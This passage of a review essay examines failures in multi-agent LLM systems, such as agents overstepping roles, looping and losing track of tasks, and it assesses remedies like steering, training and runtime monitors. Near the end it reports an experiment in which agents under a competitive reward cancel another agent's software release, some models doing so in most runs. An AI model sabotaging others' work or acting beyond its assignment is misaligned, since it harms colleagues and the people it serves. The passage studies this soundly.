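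The new prompts also drop the sentence about sharing an interest in completing the customer's task, which was the closest thing in ChatDev to the unifying ideology that Selznick described. Success did not fall, so the sentence probably had little effect. Most of the new prompts still mention the customer's requirements near the end.

The original workflow takes a program through the phases once. The new one can return to earlier phases, and it ends only when the Chief Technology Officer confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The extra attempts might improve the program even if the agents kept to their roles no better than before. A fairer comparison would give the original ChatDev the same number of model calls, for instance by running it several times and keeping the best program.

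### Clearer roles for mathematics problems

Cemri and colleagues ran a larger experiment in AG2, where a student agent and an assistant agent that can run Python code solve a problem together. They took 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems altered to make them trickier, and repeated each test six times. One new version of the system had a better structured prompt with a section for checking the answer. The other divided the work among a Problem Solver that reasons without tools, a Coder, and a Verifier, the only agent that can end the conversation.

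| Version | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% ± 1.94 | 84.25% ± 1.86 |
| Improved prompt | 89.75% ± 1.44 | 89.00% ± 1.38 |
| Three specialised roles | 85.50% ± 1.18 | 88.83% ± 1.51 |

The specialised roles gained less than one point with GPT-4. A Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of results, gave a p-value of 0.4, so a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time if the roles had no effect. With GPT-4o, both new versions beat the original with a p-value of 0.03. If the researchers used the paired form of the test, this is the lowest p-value possible with six repetitions, and it means that each new version beat the original in all six. But every repetition used the same 200 problems, so the test shows that the gain was stable on these problems and is weaker evidence of a gain on others.

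The improved prompt helped both models without assigning new roles. Part of its success may come from a rule to answer "None" if a problem lacks necessary data. In one AG2 trace, the assistant kept replying that it needed more information about some ribbon and gift bows, and the other agent kept telling it to continue. The new rule would let such a conversation end. The Verifier's prompt contains the same rule, so the rule may also explain some of the gain from specialised roles with GPT-4o.

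Cemri and colleagues also had their LLM judge label traces before and after the changes. In both frameworks, the new workflows reduced the number of failure labels more than the new prompts did. But fewer failure labels did not reliably mean better results, since in AG2 the three-role version never gave more correct answers than the improved prompt.

### Training agents on their role descriptions

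Zhou and colleagues trained the base model to keep to a role, using a measure they call role clarity. They took the idea from research on organisations, which links clear roles to better performance.

The measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Let *bᵢ* be the embedding of everything agent *i* wrote during a task, and *rⱼ* the embedding of role description *j*. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, *sᵢⱼ* = cos(*bᵢ*, *rⱼ*). A function called softmax then converts each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

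*pᵢⱼ* = exp(*sᵢⱼ* / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(*sᵢₖ* / *τ*)

The constant *τ* determines how much small differences in similarity count. If an agent's behaviour matched only its own role, *pᵢᵢ* would be 1 and its other shares would be 0. Zhou and colleagues measure how far the whole team is from this ideal and turn the distance into a score:

‖*M*‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − *pᵢᵢ*)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *pᵢⱼ*² )

role clarity = 1 / (1 + ‖*M*‖)

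For example, a reviewer's text might have shares of 0.8 for the reviewer role and 0.2 for the programmer role, while the programmer's text has shares of 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is then √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.32, and role clarity is about 0.76. If all four shares were 0.5, the distance would be 1 and role clarity would be 0.5.

For training data, Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on SWE-Dev, a set of tasks that add features to existing software. They kept the conversations between the chief executive and the product officer that ended with the marker in the correct form. They then trained each of the two agents with LoRA, an inexpensive method that adds small matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The training minimises

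*L* = *L*(text) + *λ* *L*(role), with *L*(role) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *pᵢᵢ*

The first term is low when the model reproduces the selected conversations well. The second is low when an agent's text resembles its own role description more than the other role descriptions. The constant *λ* weights the second term.

The table shows results on 500 test tasks from SWE-Dev. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version of the two agents | Overstepping, Qwen | Role clarity, Qwen | Overstepping, Llama | Role clarity, Llama |
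|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 0.53 | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Trained without the clarity term | 10.6% | 0.52 | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| Trained with the clarity term | 8.4% | 0.91 | 0.2% | 0.85 |

Ordinary training on the selected conversations accounted for nearly all of the reduction in overstepping. Adding the clarity term reduced it by another two points with Qwen and not at all with Llama. The term did raise the role clarity score, but it optimises that score directly. Without the term, Llama's overstepping disappeared while its score hardly moved. If the score covers only the two trained agents, it is 0.5 when their behaviour fits both roles equally well. The score seems to be a poor measure of overstepping.

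The overstepping rate has a different problem, because it apparently depends on the same ending marker that Zhou and colleagues used to select the training data. For the untrained Qwen, the rate is 46.4% under one rule about the marker's format and 67.0% under another. A model trained on conversations with correct endings learns to write correct endings, which may by itself explain some of the improvement.

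The reported rate of overstepping depends on how it is measured. On SRDD, a collection of 1,200 software requests, Zhou and colleagues found overstepping in 81.33% of tasks with the untrained Qwen. Yang and colleagues used the same framework, model and collection and found it in 42.67%, even though they also counted overstepping by the reviewer.

After training, Qwen's rate on SRDD fell to 15.54%, but the quality of its programs rose only from 0.6769 to 0.6909, and slightly fewer of them ran. Llama's rate fell from 62.25% to zero, and the quality of its programs rose from 0.6174 to 0.6763. Quality is the average of three scores: the share of programs without placeholders, the share that run, and the similarity between the request and the code. Zhou and colleagues call this average a task success rate in their summary, but a currency converter that gives wrong amounts could score well on all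 three.

They also trained one agent at a time. With Llama, training only the chief executive reduced overstepping from 43.4% to 0.65%, while training only the product officer reduced it to 15.6%. With Qwen, training the product officer helped more, leaving overstepping at 18.0%, compared with 40.6% after training the chief executive. How well an agent keeps to its role therefore seems to depend on its partner. An agent that has just received code will probably write more code, and one whose partner ends the discussion promptly has fewer chances to overstep.

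### Strengthening the role prompt inside the model

Yang and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and intervene while it is writing. Their method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering, works on activations, the numbers a model computes in each of its layers as it processes a text. They gave the model the same subtask with and without the role instruction and found that the instruction shifted the activations in a consistent direction. The average shift over *N* subtasks is the role's steering vector:

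*v* = (1/*N*) Σₙ (*hₙ* with the instruction − *hₙ* without it)

Here *hₙ* is the list of activations in one chosen layer at the last token of the input.

A detector then estimates how likely it is that the agent is overstepping. To train it, Yang and colleagues collected outputs in which agents kept to their roles and outputs in which they overstepped. The detector multiplies the activations by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p* between 0 and 1 with the function *σ*. Before each new token, the method uses this probability to adjust the activations:

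*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

new *h* = *h* + *α* *p* *v*

The constant *α* sets the overall strength and is 1.2 for Qwen. The method adds 1.08 times the average effect of the role instruction if the detector gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.06 times that effect if the probability is 0.05.

In one example, a reviewer examines a program that should present cultural facts but only prints a greeting. Without steering, the reviewer lists what is missing and then rewrites the program. The detector's estimate begins to rise before any code appears. With steering, the reviewer says the Programmer should add a source of facts and a way to display them.

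Yang and colleagues conclude that activations differ between agents that keep to their roles and agents that overstep. This is true of their data, but the detector may mainly recognise text that contains code. They trained it on activations from the end of each finished output, when an overstepping reviewer has written code and an adherent one has not. The early rise in the example suggests that it detects something more, but the rise could also occur because code is likely to follow a phrase announcing an updated version.

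They prepared the steering vectors and detectors on SWE-Dev and tested them on SRDD. They steered only the roles that often overstepped: the chief executive, product officer and reviewer in ChatDev, and the two managers in MetaGPT. The results below are for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatDev | 42.67% | 0.7552 | 341 | 37,700 |
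| One good and one bad example in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.8125 | 294 | 31,900 |
| GPT-4o checks each reply and can request a new one | 15.25% | 0.8113 | 461 | 51,300 |
| LoRA training on adherent outputs | 11.50% | 0.8302 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Steering adjusted by the detector | 7.75% | 0.8383 | 211 | 24,300 |
| Steering at constant strength | 5.92% | 0.8207 | 207 | 22,800 |

With the adjusted steering, the number of outputs in which an agent overstepped its role fell from 987 to 132. Yang and colleagues also tested MetaGPT and Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four combinations of framework and model, quality rose by 10.0% to 11.1% and tasks took 33% to 38% less time. Preparing the method for one role took about a ninth of the computation of LoRA training.

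The plain prompt with two examples achieved more than two-thirds of the gain in quality and needs no access to the model's activations, so it makes sense for a developer to try it first.

Constant steering kept agents in role more often than adjusted steering, but the programs were worse, and Yang and colleagues occasionally saw meaningless output. Steering toward a role can evidently be too strong. The meaningless output is not evidence of role commitment, because an agent that produces nonsense is not pursuing its role's goal at the expense of the task.

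Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged the results and presumably also supplied the detector's training labels. If so, the method could partly reflect how GPT-4o classifies overstepping. GPT-4o agreed closely with manual labels, which makes this less of a concern, but the manual check covered only ChatDev with Qwen.

### How much overstepping costs

The steering results allow a rough check on whether overstepping itself, rather than harder tasks, explains why Yang and colleagues found poorer results in ChatDev tasks with overstepping. If their comparison used the same 1,200 tasks, the average quality of 0.7552 implies about 0.829 for tasks without overstepping and 0.657 for tasks with it. If overstepping also caused the whole difference (20.75% in quality and 86.24% in time), reducing it from 42.67% to 7.75% of tasks should raise average quality to about 0.815.

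The measured average was 0.838, which is higher than removing all overstepping should produce. Tasks were also faster than expected. By this calculation, a task without overstepping takes about 250 seconds, but the average task with steering took 211. Steering must therefore have some other benefit, so the improvement it brings does not measure how much overstepping hurts performance. It might make replies shorter, or make an agent's comments more useful in tasks where the agent would not have overstepped anyway.

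The study by Zhou and colleagues suggests a smaller effect. If overstepping lowered quality by a fifth, their training should have raised Qwen's average on SRDD from 0.68 to about 0.79, but it reached only 0.69. The two studies measured overstepping differently, so this calculation doesn't show that overstepping is harmless. It probably does some harm, since unneeded code takes time to write and other agents then have to process it. The amount of harm is uncertain because every method that reduced overstepping also changed other things about the agents' output.

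### Rewriting messages before other agents read them

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell model access usually do not provide. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) describe Agent Trajectory Control (*ATC*), a controller that works on finished messages instead. Each role has a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviour, and the controller has a message rewritten to fit the contract before the other agents receive it. In one example, an Executor agent announces that it will mark a request as approved in the shared memory. The rewritten message leaves the update to the Memory-Writer and the confirmation to the Verifier.

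An embedding model first turns the message and its context into a list of numbers, *z*. Each role has a space built from 16 directions, which the researchers derive from the role description and examples of good behaviour. *Pz* is the part of *z* that lies within the agent's own role space, and *Qz* is the part that lies within the combined space of all the other roles. The controller calculates a drift score:

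*E* = ‖*z* − *Pz*‖² + ‖*Qz*‖² + 0.5 *D*(speech) + 0.75 *D*(contract)

The first term measures how far the message departs from the agent's own role, and the second measures how far it strays into other roles. *D*(speech) covers types of statement that the role does not permit, such as delegating work, and *D*(contract) counts breaches of the contract.

The controller then calculates a target *z*′ within the agent's own role space by minimising

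‖*z*′ − *z*‖² + *λ* ‖*Qz*′‖²

The first part keeps the target close to the original message, and the second keeps it away from other roles. The constant *λ* is normally 0.5. A language model rewrites the message, and the controller scores the new version. In the published algorithm, the controller releases that version whatever the score. It is also unclear how a list of numbers can guide a model that accepts only text. For such models, Maliha and colleagues describe the step only as a revision under the role's constraints.

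In a pilot, Maliha and colleagues used fixed criteria to classify messages as stable or drifted. The average drift score was 0.36 for stable messages and 1.47 for drifted ones. The first two terms of the score were correlated (*r* = 0.76). They infer that agents usually leave their roles by moving towards another agent's role. A weak hold on the role predicts this, but it also predicts movement towards a general assistant's habits.

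However, part of the correlation comes from how the measure is defined. In a space with only two perpendicular directions, one for planning and one for verifying, any part of a message that is not verifying must be planning, so the first two terms would always be equal. The real space has many more directions, but the other roles' combined space probably still covers much of what an agent might write outside its own role.

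The main tests used teams of ten or twelve agents on three sets of tasks. One set, EntCollabBench, simulates company workflows with permissions and approvals. A team of twelve agents with at least five families of base models completed 59.2% of its tasks with role prompts alone and 76.4% with ATC. The best of the seven baselines, a fixed workflow in the style of MetaGPT, reached 66.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, the team using ATC resolved 44.2% of tasks, compared with 36.4% for the fixed workflow. When Maliha and colleagues asked an agent to do another agent's job, the success rate on EntCollabBench was 42.5% with role prompts alone and 70.8% with ATC.

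These are large gains, but several details make them hard to interpret:

- The paper does not name the base models and refers readers to a configuration file in the released code.
- ATC is designed to reduce the drift score, so a lower drift score is not independent evidence that it works.
- An automatic judge separately rated 93.5% of ATC's messages as consistent with the agent's role. But it also gave 65.8% to a single agent doing all the work, which has no colleague's role to enter, and only 67.4% to the team with role prompts alone.
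- Rewriting every message should roughly double the number of model calls, yet ATC averaged 15.2 calls per task and the team with role prompts alone 12.4.
- With rewriting switched off, ATC still completed 69.7% of tasks, about ten points more than role prompts alone, and it is unclear what else could have changed the messages.

There may be good explanations, such as shorter conversations with ATC. But the experiment's results deserve less weight than those from steering until another team repeats it.

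Strict enforcement could also cause failures. If the Navigator in the Pylint case had included its repair in the report, a controller like ATC might have removed it. Maliha and colleagues examined 100 messages in which roles legitimately overlapped and rated 5.6% of the corrections as harmful. When they quadrupled *λ*, harmful corrections rose to 18.4% and task success fell from 76.4% to 73.6%. This is modest evidence that a system can separate roles too strictly, although the harm here came from the controller rather than from an agent's own commitment to its role.

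### What a stronger role signal says about the cause

Steering is the most informative of these experiments about why agents leave their roles. The steering vector contains no solution to the task, and averaging over many subtasks removes most of what is specific to any one of them. It mainly strengthens the effect of the role instruction. Steering helped, which it should not have done if Qwen were unable to review a program without rewriting it. Qwen could therefore probably do the assigned job all along, which suggests that it left its role because the role instruction affected it too weakly.

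The training results from Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion for Qwen. Qwen generated the conversations it was trained on, so it could already behave as required, and training made it do so more often. This argument does not apply to Llama, which was trained on Qwen's conversations.

The other remedies are harder to interpret because they can give agents new information. A good and a bad example show a reviewer where its job ends, as do ATC's contracts and the new ChatDev prompts. If the old role specification didn't define that limit, the improvement may come from fixing a fault in the system's design.

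The steering results also do not rule out vague wording as the cause. ChatDev's original text is vague about who fixes bugs, and steering might compensate for that as well as for the text's weak influence on the agent. One test would be to tell the reviewer plainly not to edit code. If it still overstepped, and steering still reduced the overstepping, vague wording would be a much less likely cause.

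Another useful control would be to steer the reviewer with a different role's vector, or with a random vector of the same length. The reviewer's vector comes from comparing a prompt that has a role instruction with one that doesn't, so it may encode something general, such as a tendency to write prose instead of code. If the tester's vector worked just as well on the reviewer, the effect would have little to do with the reviewer's role.

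The conclusion about ability also covers only the ability to leave certain work to others, which is easier than doing one's own work well. A reviewer agent that misreads a loop and reports a nonexistent fault is still keeping to its role, and the quality scores might not reveal the mistake. The experiments tested steering and role-clarity training only on 2024 models with seven or eight billion parameters. Much larger models may overstep their roles for different reasons.

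The results are evidence against one form of role commitment, in which a reviewer rewrites code because it is pursuing its goal of removing faults. A stronger role signal should make such a reviewer rewrite code more often, but in these experiments it did so less often. The results provide no evidence about agents that harm the task by doing too much of their own job, because the judge counted only work that belonged to another role. A reviewer that kept requesting changes to a finished program would have counted as staying in role.

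## Why agents repeat steps, and what stops them

Step repetition is far more common than role violation in MAST's data, but the experiments on role overstepping don't explain it. The label means only that an agent redid a finished step. At least five causes can produce this, and they look much the same in a trace.

### Five causes behind one label

Suppose a Navigator searches a codebase for the same function three times, although no file has changed. The Planner may have requested the search each time. The first result may have dropped out of the Navigator's prompt, or the framework may have no rule for ending the search. The base model may be continuing a pattern in its own earlier messages. The first two searches may also have failed because of a bad connection, in which case it made sense to try again.

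| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | What should end the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator issues the same subtask again | A request with the same content comes before each repeat | A record of finished subtasks that the orchestrator has to check |
| Earlier messages have dropped out of the prompt | The model's input just before the repeat lacks the earlier result | Putting the result back |
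| No rule ends the exchange | The work is finished or impossible, and every message still triggers a reply | A stopping rule in the program |
| The model copies its own recent text | The model had the earlier result, nobody asked for a repeat, and the wording is nearly the same | Deleting the earlier repeats, or more randomness in the choice of words |
| The agent retries after an error | An error comes first, and the agent changes something or the error was temporary | Nothing, because the repeat is not a failure |

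To tell whether lost messages or copying caused a repeated step, a researcher needs the exact prompt for each call to the model, which a log of the agents' messages may not include. MAST helps by labeling lost history, restarted conversations and missed endings separately, but Cemri and colleagues warn that an automatic judge may confuse failure modes that have similar symptoms and different causes.

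The causes can also combine. If a Planner loses the Navigator's report, it will probably request the same search again, and someone who looks only at the Navigator will blame the wrong agent.

### The ribbon problem

The AG2 conversation about ribbon and gift bows shows how misleading a loop can look. The math problem doesn't give the amount of ribbon or the size of the bows, and the assistant, apparently GPT-4, points this out. The other party, mathproxyagent, replies, "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query," and adds a reminder to put the answer in a box. The assistant explains in different words that it needs more information, and mathproxyagent sends the same reply. The printed part of the trace contains three such rounds.

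If both parties were people, this would look like a clear case of role commitment. The proxy seems to have the job of getting an answer, and it keeps asking even after it learns there isn't one.

But the program sends these replies without using a language model. Microsoft's *An agent implementation of MathChat*, the original code for this arrangement, contains the sentence word for word as a fixed string. The proxy searches each message from the assistant for a block of program code and sends the string if it finds none. AG2's *MathUserProxyAgent*, a reference page for a later version, also lists a preset reply for cases in which neither code nor a language model has produced one. Because the program causes the loop, the loop is not evidence that an agent was persistent.

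The conversation ends only when the assistant sends a message with a boxed answer and no code, or when the proxy reaches its limit of 15 automatic replies in a row. AG2's tutorial *Auto Generated Agent Chat* gives the same condition about the box and advises users who write their own prompts to keep an instruction about it. The assistant's prompt did not yet contain the rule about answering "None" and called for a box only when the assistant had the answer, so the assistant was following its instructions when it left the box out.

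The designers had little reason to plan for a problem that can't be answered. *MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested the arrangement with GPT-4 on 1,192 difficult competition problems, all of which have answers. The ribbon problem comes from a test in which some problems evidently lack necessary data.

Cemri and colleagues correctly label the trace as a missed ending, but their name for this failure mode, "unawareness of termination conditions", fits less well because a fixed string cannot be aware of anything. The case also affects how to read their totals, because 597 of the 1,642 traces in their full collection (36%) come from the MathChat arrangement in AG2. It is uncertain how many contain this loop, but any count of repeated steps or missed endings in those runs partly measures the behaviour of the proxy program.

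The same program handles failed calculations more carefully. If a piece of code gives the same result as the previous one, the program produces a note suggesting a new approach, although the first version seems to return this note without sending it to the assistant. After a fourth message with failed code, it sends the assistant an instruction to reconsider the step or solve it without the tool. If the connection to Wolfram Alpha fails, it sends the same query up to 20 times, pausing for a second after each failure. Repeating the query is sensible when only the connection is at fault, although a count of identical queries could make it look like a loop. These checks apply only to messages with code, so they could not have stopped the ribbon conversation.

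### Starting again with the same words

In a HyperAgent trace, language models do write the repeated text. The task, matplotlib-23563, concerns an error that occurred because lines in three-dimensional charts lacked an attribute the drawing code expected. The Planner writes a paragraph about finding the root cause and proposes to start by examining the code and reproducing the problem. The same paragraph appears again later in the trace. The Navigator also twice begins a search for the relevant class, with identical text and the same first step.

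Cemri and colleagues label this as step repetition, a conversation reset and a role violation. They report that the agents failed to reproduce the problem and then took unrelated steps to look for something to edit. Their excerpt leaves out the text between the repeats, so it does not show why the agents started again.

Lost history is a plausible cause. A language model that receives the same input twice will often write the same opening, particularly if its settings allow little randomness. If the Planner's second prompt contained the bug report but not the work done since, the Planner would probably write the same paragraph again. If the Planner then sent the same request and the Navigator had kept nothing from its first search, the Navigator could have repeated itself too.

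The Planner may instead have copied its earlier paragraph from the prompt. Deleting the paragraph from the second prompt and running the model again would test this. If the Planner still produced the paragraph, it could not have been copying it. The logging software may also have recorded one message twice, in which case the trace contains more repetition than occurred.

The repetition is less likely to have been a reasonable retry. The agents had good reason to begin again after failing to reproduce the problem, but a Planner that had learned from the failure would presumably have changed its plan.

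Strong commitment to roles explains little here, because the agents drift away from their jobs as the run goes on. The Planner asks the Editor to write a reply to the user that recommends a newer version of Matplotlib and suggests drawing points instead of lines. In the end, the Planner decides to wait for the user's response. This is how a general chat assistant deals with a customer, and it fits weak commitment to the role better than excessive commitment.

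### Repetition within a single model

Language models repeated themselves long before developers combined them into multi-agent systems. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces research on the problem back to 2018. Repetition became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

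The team tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Each model attempted each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, a setting that controls randomness. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely next token. A response counted as looping if it contained the same stretch of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

All the models looped at low temperatures, and the smaller ones looped more. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its larger teacher model, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. Harder problems also led to more looping. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

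These results suggest that models loop partly because they cannot find the next step. A follow-up test supports this more directly. Pipis and colleagues took a response in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, cut it off just before the final loop, and had QwQ-32B continue it. The larger model made substantial progress without looping, so the earlier text did not make the loop inevitable.

They explain the effect with a small calculation. Suppose that in the training data, an easy step such as restating a fact comes next with probability *p*, and the correct new step comes next with probability 1 − *p*. The correct step depends on the problem. If the model cannot tell which of *n* possible new steps is correct, training leads it to divide the probability among them:

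*P*(easy step) = *p*

*P*(each new step) = (1 − *p*) / *n*

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the easy step and 0.14 to the correct one. At temperature 0 it will therefore choose the easy step, even though the correct step was more than twice as likely in the training data. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model will choose it again. Small models trained with these proportions to find a path through a star-shaped network looped heavily at low temperatures and much less at higher ones.

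Models can also loop when no step is especially hard. If several steps are about equally good, small errors in learning make the model favour a few of them, and it tends to favour the same ones when a similar situation returns. On a divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. The restarts in the HyperAgent trace are more like this than like a model repeating a phrase hundreds of times.

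Once a loop has begun, each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to the same text following again. This gives limited support to the idea that six sets of review comments in a prompt make a seventh more likely. The support is limited because a reviewer's comments differ from round to round, and because Pipis and colleagues think the effect speeds up loops that have other causes.

Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher model. The researchers call raising the temperature a stopgap because the small models still assign too little probability to the steps that make progress.

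Raising the temperature could also help diagnose loops between agents. It would not change the fixed reply in the ribbon conversation. A Navigator that had lost its earlier results would reword the search but still run it again. If it had the results and was copying its own messages, it should sometimes do something new. A new action would not prove that the agent had been copying, though, because extra randomness can also lead an agent away from a step it repeated for another reason.

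All of these experiments concern single responses to mathematics problems, from models with at most 32 billion parameters. An agent usually receives a tool result or a message between repeats, which could break the pattern. Still, the calculation fits what agents often do. When a Navigator does not know which line causes a bug, searching again is easy and always possible.

### Moving control into a program

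If a model tends to choose easy steps, a developer can have an ordinary program choose the next step instead. Jha and colleagues did this for diagnosing faults in computer systems. Their original agent chose its own steps and often repeated tool calls or abandoned its plan. In the new design, the program keeps a list of the components it still needs to examine and a record of every judgement so far. The language model sees one component at a time and judges whether it is healthy, the origin of the fault or merely affected by it. The model can also leave a component undecided.

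The program returns to a component only when the judgement on a neighbouring one has changed, so there is new information. If the judgement on a component changes back and forth too often, the program marks it as undecided. The search ends when the list is empty or a fixed budget of steps runs out. These rules deal with reissued subtasks, lost results and missing endings, while still letting an agent look at something twice when it has a reason to.

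The new design scored about seven times as high as the original agents on a version of F1 that depends on what most of the repeated runs got right. But the score measures diagnoses, not repeated steps, and the design also changes what the model reads. The order of the work also seems to matter by itself. When the team rearranged the original agents' investigations to follow the path from symptoms to causes, without adding information, majority results improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. The ledger may therefore help partly because the program follows a better order.

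### Detecting a loop while it happens

Developers can monitor a framework's runs for signs of trouble instead of changing the framework. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that do this without calling another language model. The main monitor converts each step into numbers that describe the text, the model's uncertainty and the action. It is trained on healthy runs to predict what usually comes next, and it measures how far each new step departs from that prediction.

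A single repeated step may look only slightly unusual, so the monitor adds up the departures:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *κ*)

Here *zₜ* measures how unusual step *t* is compared with steps in healthy runs, and *κ* is an allowance for normal variation. In an invented example where *κ* is 0.5 and every step in a loop scores 1.0, the total rises by 0.5 per step and passes an alarm threshold of 1.8 at the fourth step. The monitor processes each step in less than a millisecond.

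The tests covered 2,823 runs, most of them with small models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and some with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main monitor detected between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the set of runs, but at most 20% of the cases in which an agent had received the wrong document.

However, Dubey deliberately introduced most of the failures, and these may be easier to recognise than natural ones. On natural failures, the monitors did no better than chance unless Dubey adjusted them to the new runs. They also transferred poorly between models. A monitor prepared on Qwen2.5-7B raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs with Llama-3.1-8B, but it worked well when prepared on Llama's own runs. A developer would therefore need healthy runs from the same system to prepare a monitor.

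Detecting a failure helps only if something in the run then changes. Dubey returned each run that the checks had flagged to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the model simply tried again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73% with about one extra model call per run. These figures are not specific to loops. The method would probably not have helped in the ribbon conversation, because the proxy would have sent the same string after the restart.

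In the most successful form of the repair, the agent learned only which check had failed, not the correct values. This makes it more plausible that a plain notice would also have helped the looping agents in AutoGen's household tasks. AgentTether, a related system that Dubey describes, gives more detailed guidance after a run has failed, and repaired 59% of failed banking tasks. The two results come from different tasks and agents, so they do not show which kind of message works better.

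### Do agents repeat the steps of their own role?

If agents repeat steps because they are committed to their roles, they should repeat the steps that belong to their own role more than other steps. None of these studies compares the two, so none shows this. A MAST label applies to a whole trace and does not record which agent repeated which step. The models that Pipis and colleagues tested and the agent in the diagnosis experiments worked alone and had no assigned roles. Most of the loops in Dubey's runs occurred where the test introduced them.

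A useful comparison would have to account for how often an agent takes each kind of step. Suppose a Navigator, whose job is to search, makes 90 searches and drafts ten repairs, and that 18 of the searches and two of the drafts are needless repeats. It repeats a fifth of each, so it has no particular tendency to repeat its own job, even though nine out of ten of its repeats are searches.

If an agent repeats its role's own steps more often than other steps, the reason may be that they are the easiest ones available rather than that the agent is committed to its role. HyperAgent's Editor offers a way to separate the two explanations, because its job is to change code but it also has a search tool. When it does not know how to repair a bug, searching again is easier than writing a new repair. If it keeps searching, a preference for easy steps explains its behaviour better than its role does.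 If it keeps making the same edit after tests have shown that the edit fails, role commitment becomes more plausible.

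## When agents lose sight of the overall task

An agent can keep to its assigned job, repeat nothing and still help produce something the user did not ask for. MAST has two labels for this, task derailment and disobeying the task specification, which together account for about a fifth of its labeled failures. Neither label distinguishes an agent that put its own role ahead of the task from one that misread the task.

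### Three cases from the traces

While solving a school math problem in AG2, an agent found that John had spent $4,500 at the market, then also calculated how much money he had left. The question was apparently only about the spending. Role commitment explains little here, because the agent's job was to solve the problem and the extra calculation didn't help with that. Many school problems about shopping end by asking what is left, so the base model may have followed a familiar pattern. It may also have misread the question from the start. Asking the model to restate the question in a fresh conversation would help separate these explanations. If it restated the question correctly, it probably lost track of it while solving the problem.

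ChatDev's Wordle program, which used a fixed word list although the request had ruled one out, is harder to interpret. The requirement was probably still in the agents' input, because ChatDev's role prompt template includes the task. But it is difficult to satisfy, because a program without a word list needs an online dictionary or some other source of valid words, and the game won't run if that source is unavailable. The same program could have come from a Programmer agent that understood this and used a list anyway to deliver working code, putting its own job before the customer's wishes, or from one that misunderstood the request and never connected the list with the ban.

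ChatDev's reviewers also approved the chess program without checking it against the rules of the game. Cemri and colleagues found many such reviews in the traces they read. Agents instructed to verify the code thoroughly often checked little more than whether it compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, which mark unfinished work.

Superficial approval is poor evidence that a reviewer is committed to its role, because a reviewer committed to finding faults should find too many. Such approval somewhat resembles the behaviour of Merton's officials, who follow a procedure after losing sight of its purpose. But the prompts asked these reviewers to be thorough, so they neglected their own role's goal as well as the customer's.

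The agents probably did not lack knowledge of chess either, since Cemri and colleagues chose fairly easy programming tasks with plenty of descriptions and solutions online. Checking a long program against the rules is much harder than knowing them, while looking for leftover comments is easy. This may be the same preference for easy steps that Pipis and colleagues described in looping models. ChatDev completed more programs with a workflow that added a check against the overall objective, but that workflow also gave the agents more attempts.

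### Sabotaging another agent's work

None of these traces shows an agent knowingly choosing between two goals. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, created such a choice by making an agent's reward conflict with the limits of its assignment. Two agents with the same base model each prepare a software release on a shared platform. Each agent has a written record of which release it is responsible for, but the platform lets it cancel or restart the other agent's work, which reduces the other agent's score from 100 to 0.

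Nobody instructs the agents to interfere with each other. Agent *i* receives a reward that depends on its own score *Sᵢ* and, in some versions, on the other agent's score *Sⱼ*:

*Rᵢ* = (1 − *λ*) *Sᵢ* + *λ* (50 + (*Sᵢ* − *Sⱼ*) / 2)

Only the agent's own score counts when *λ* is 0, while the agents compete when *λ* is 1. With *λ* at 1, an agent that fails while its rival succeeds gets 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0 points, but it gets 50 if it also ruins the rival's release.

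Kanchi varied the reward, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent as an option, and whether the prompt stated the action's consequence. The agents had the tool for the action in every version. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with the other's release. When the prompt did not list the action, no agent interfered, whether or not the prompt stated the consequence.

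| Reward | Prompt lists the action | Prompt gives the consequence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

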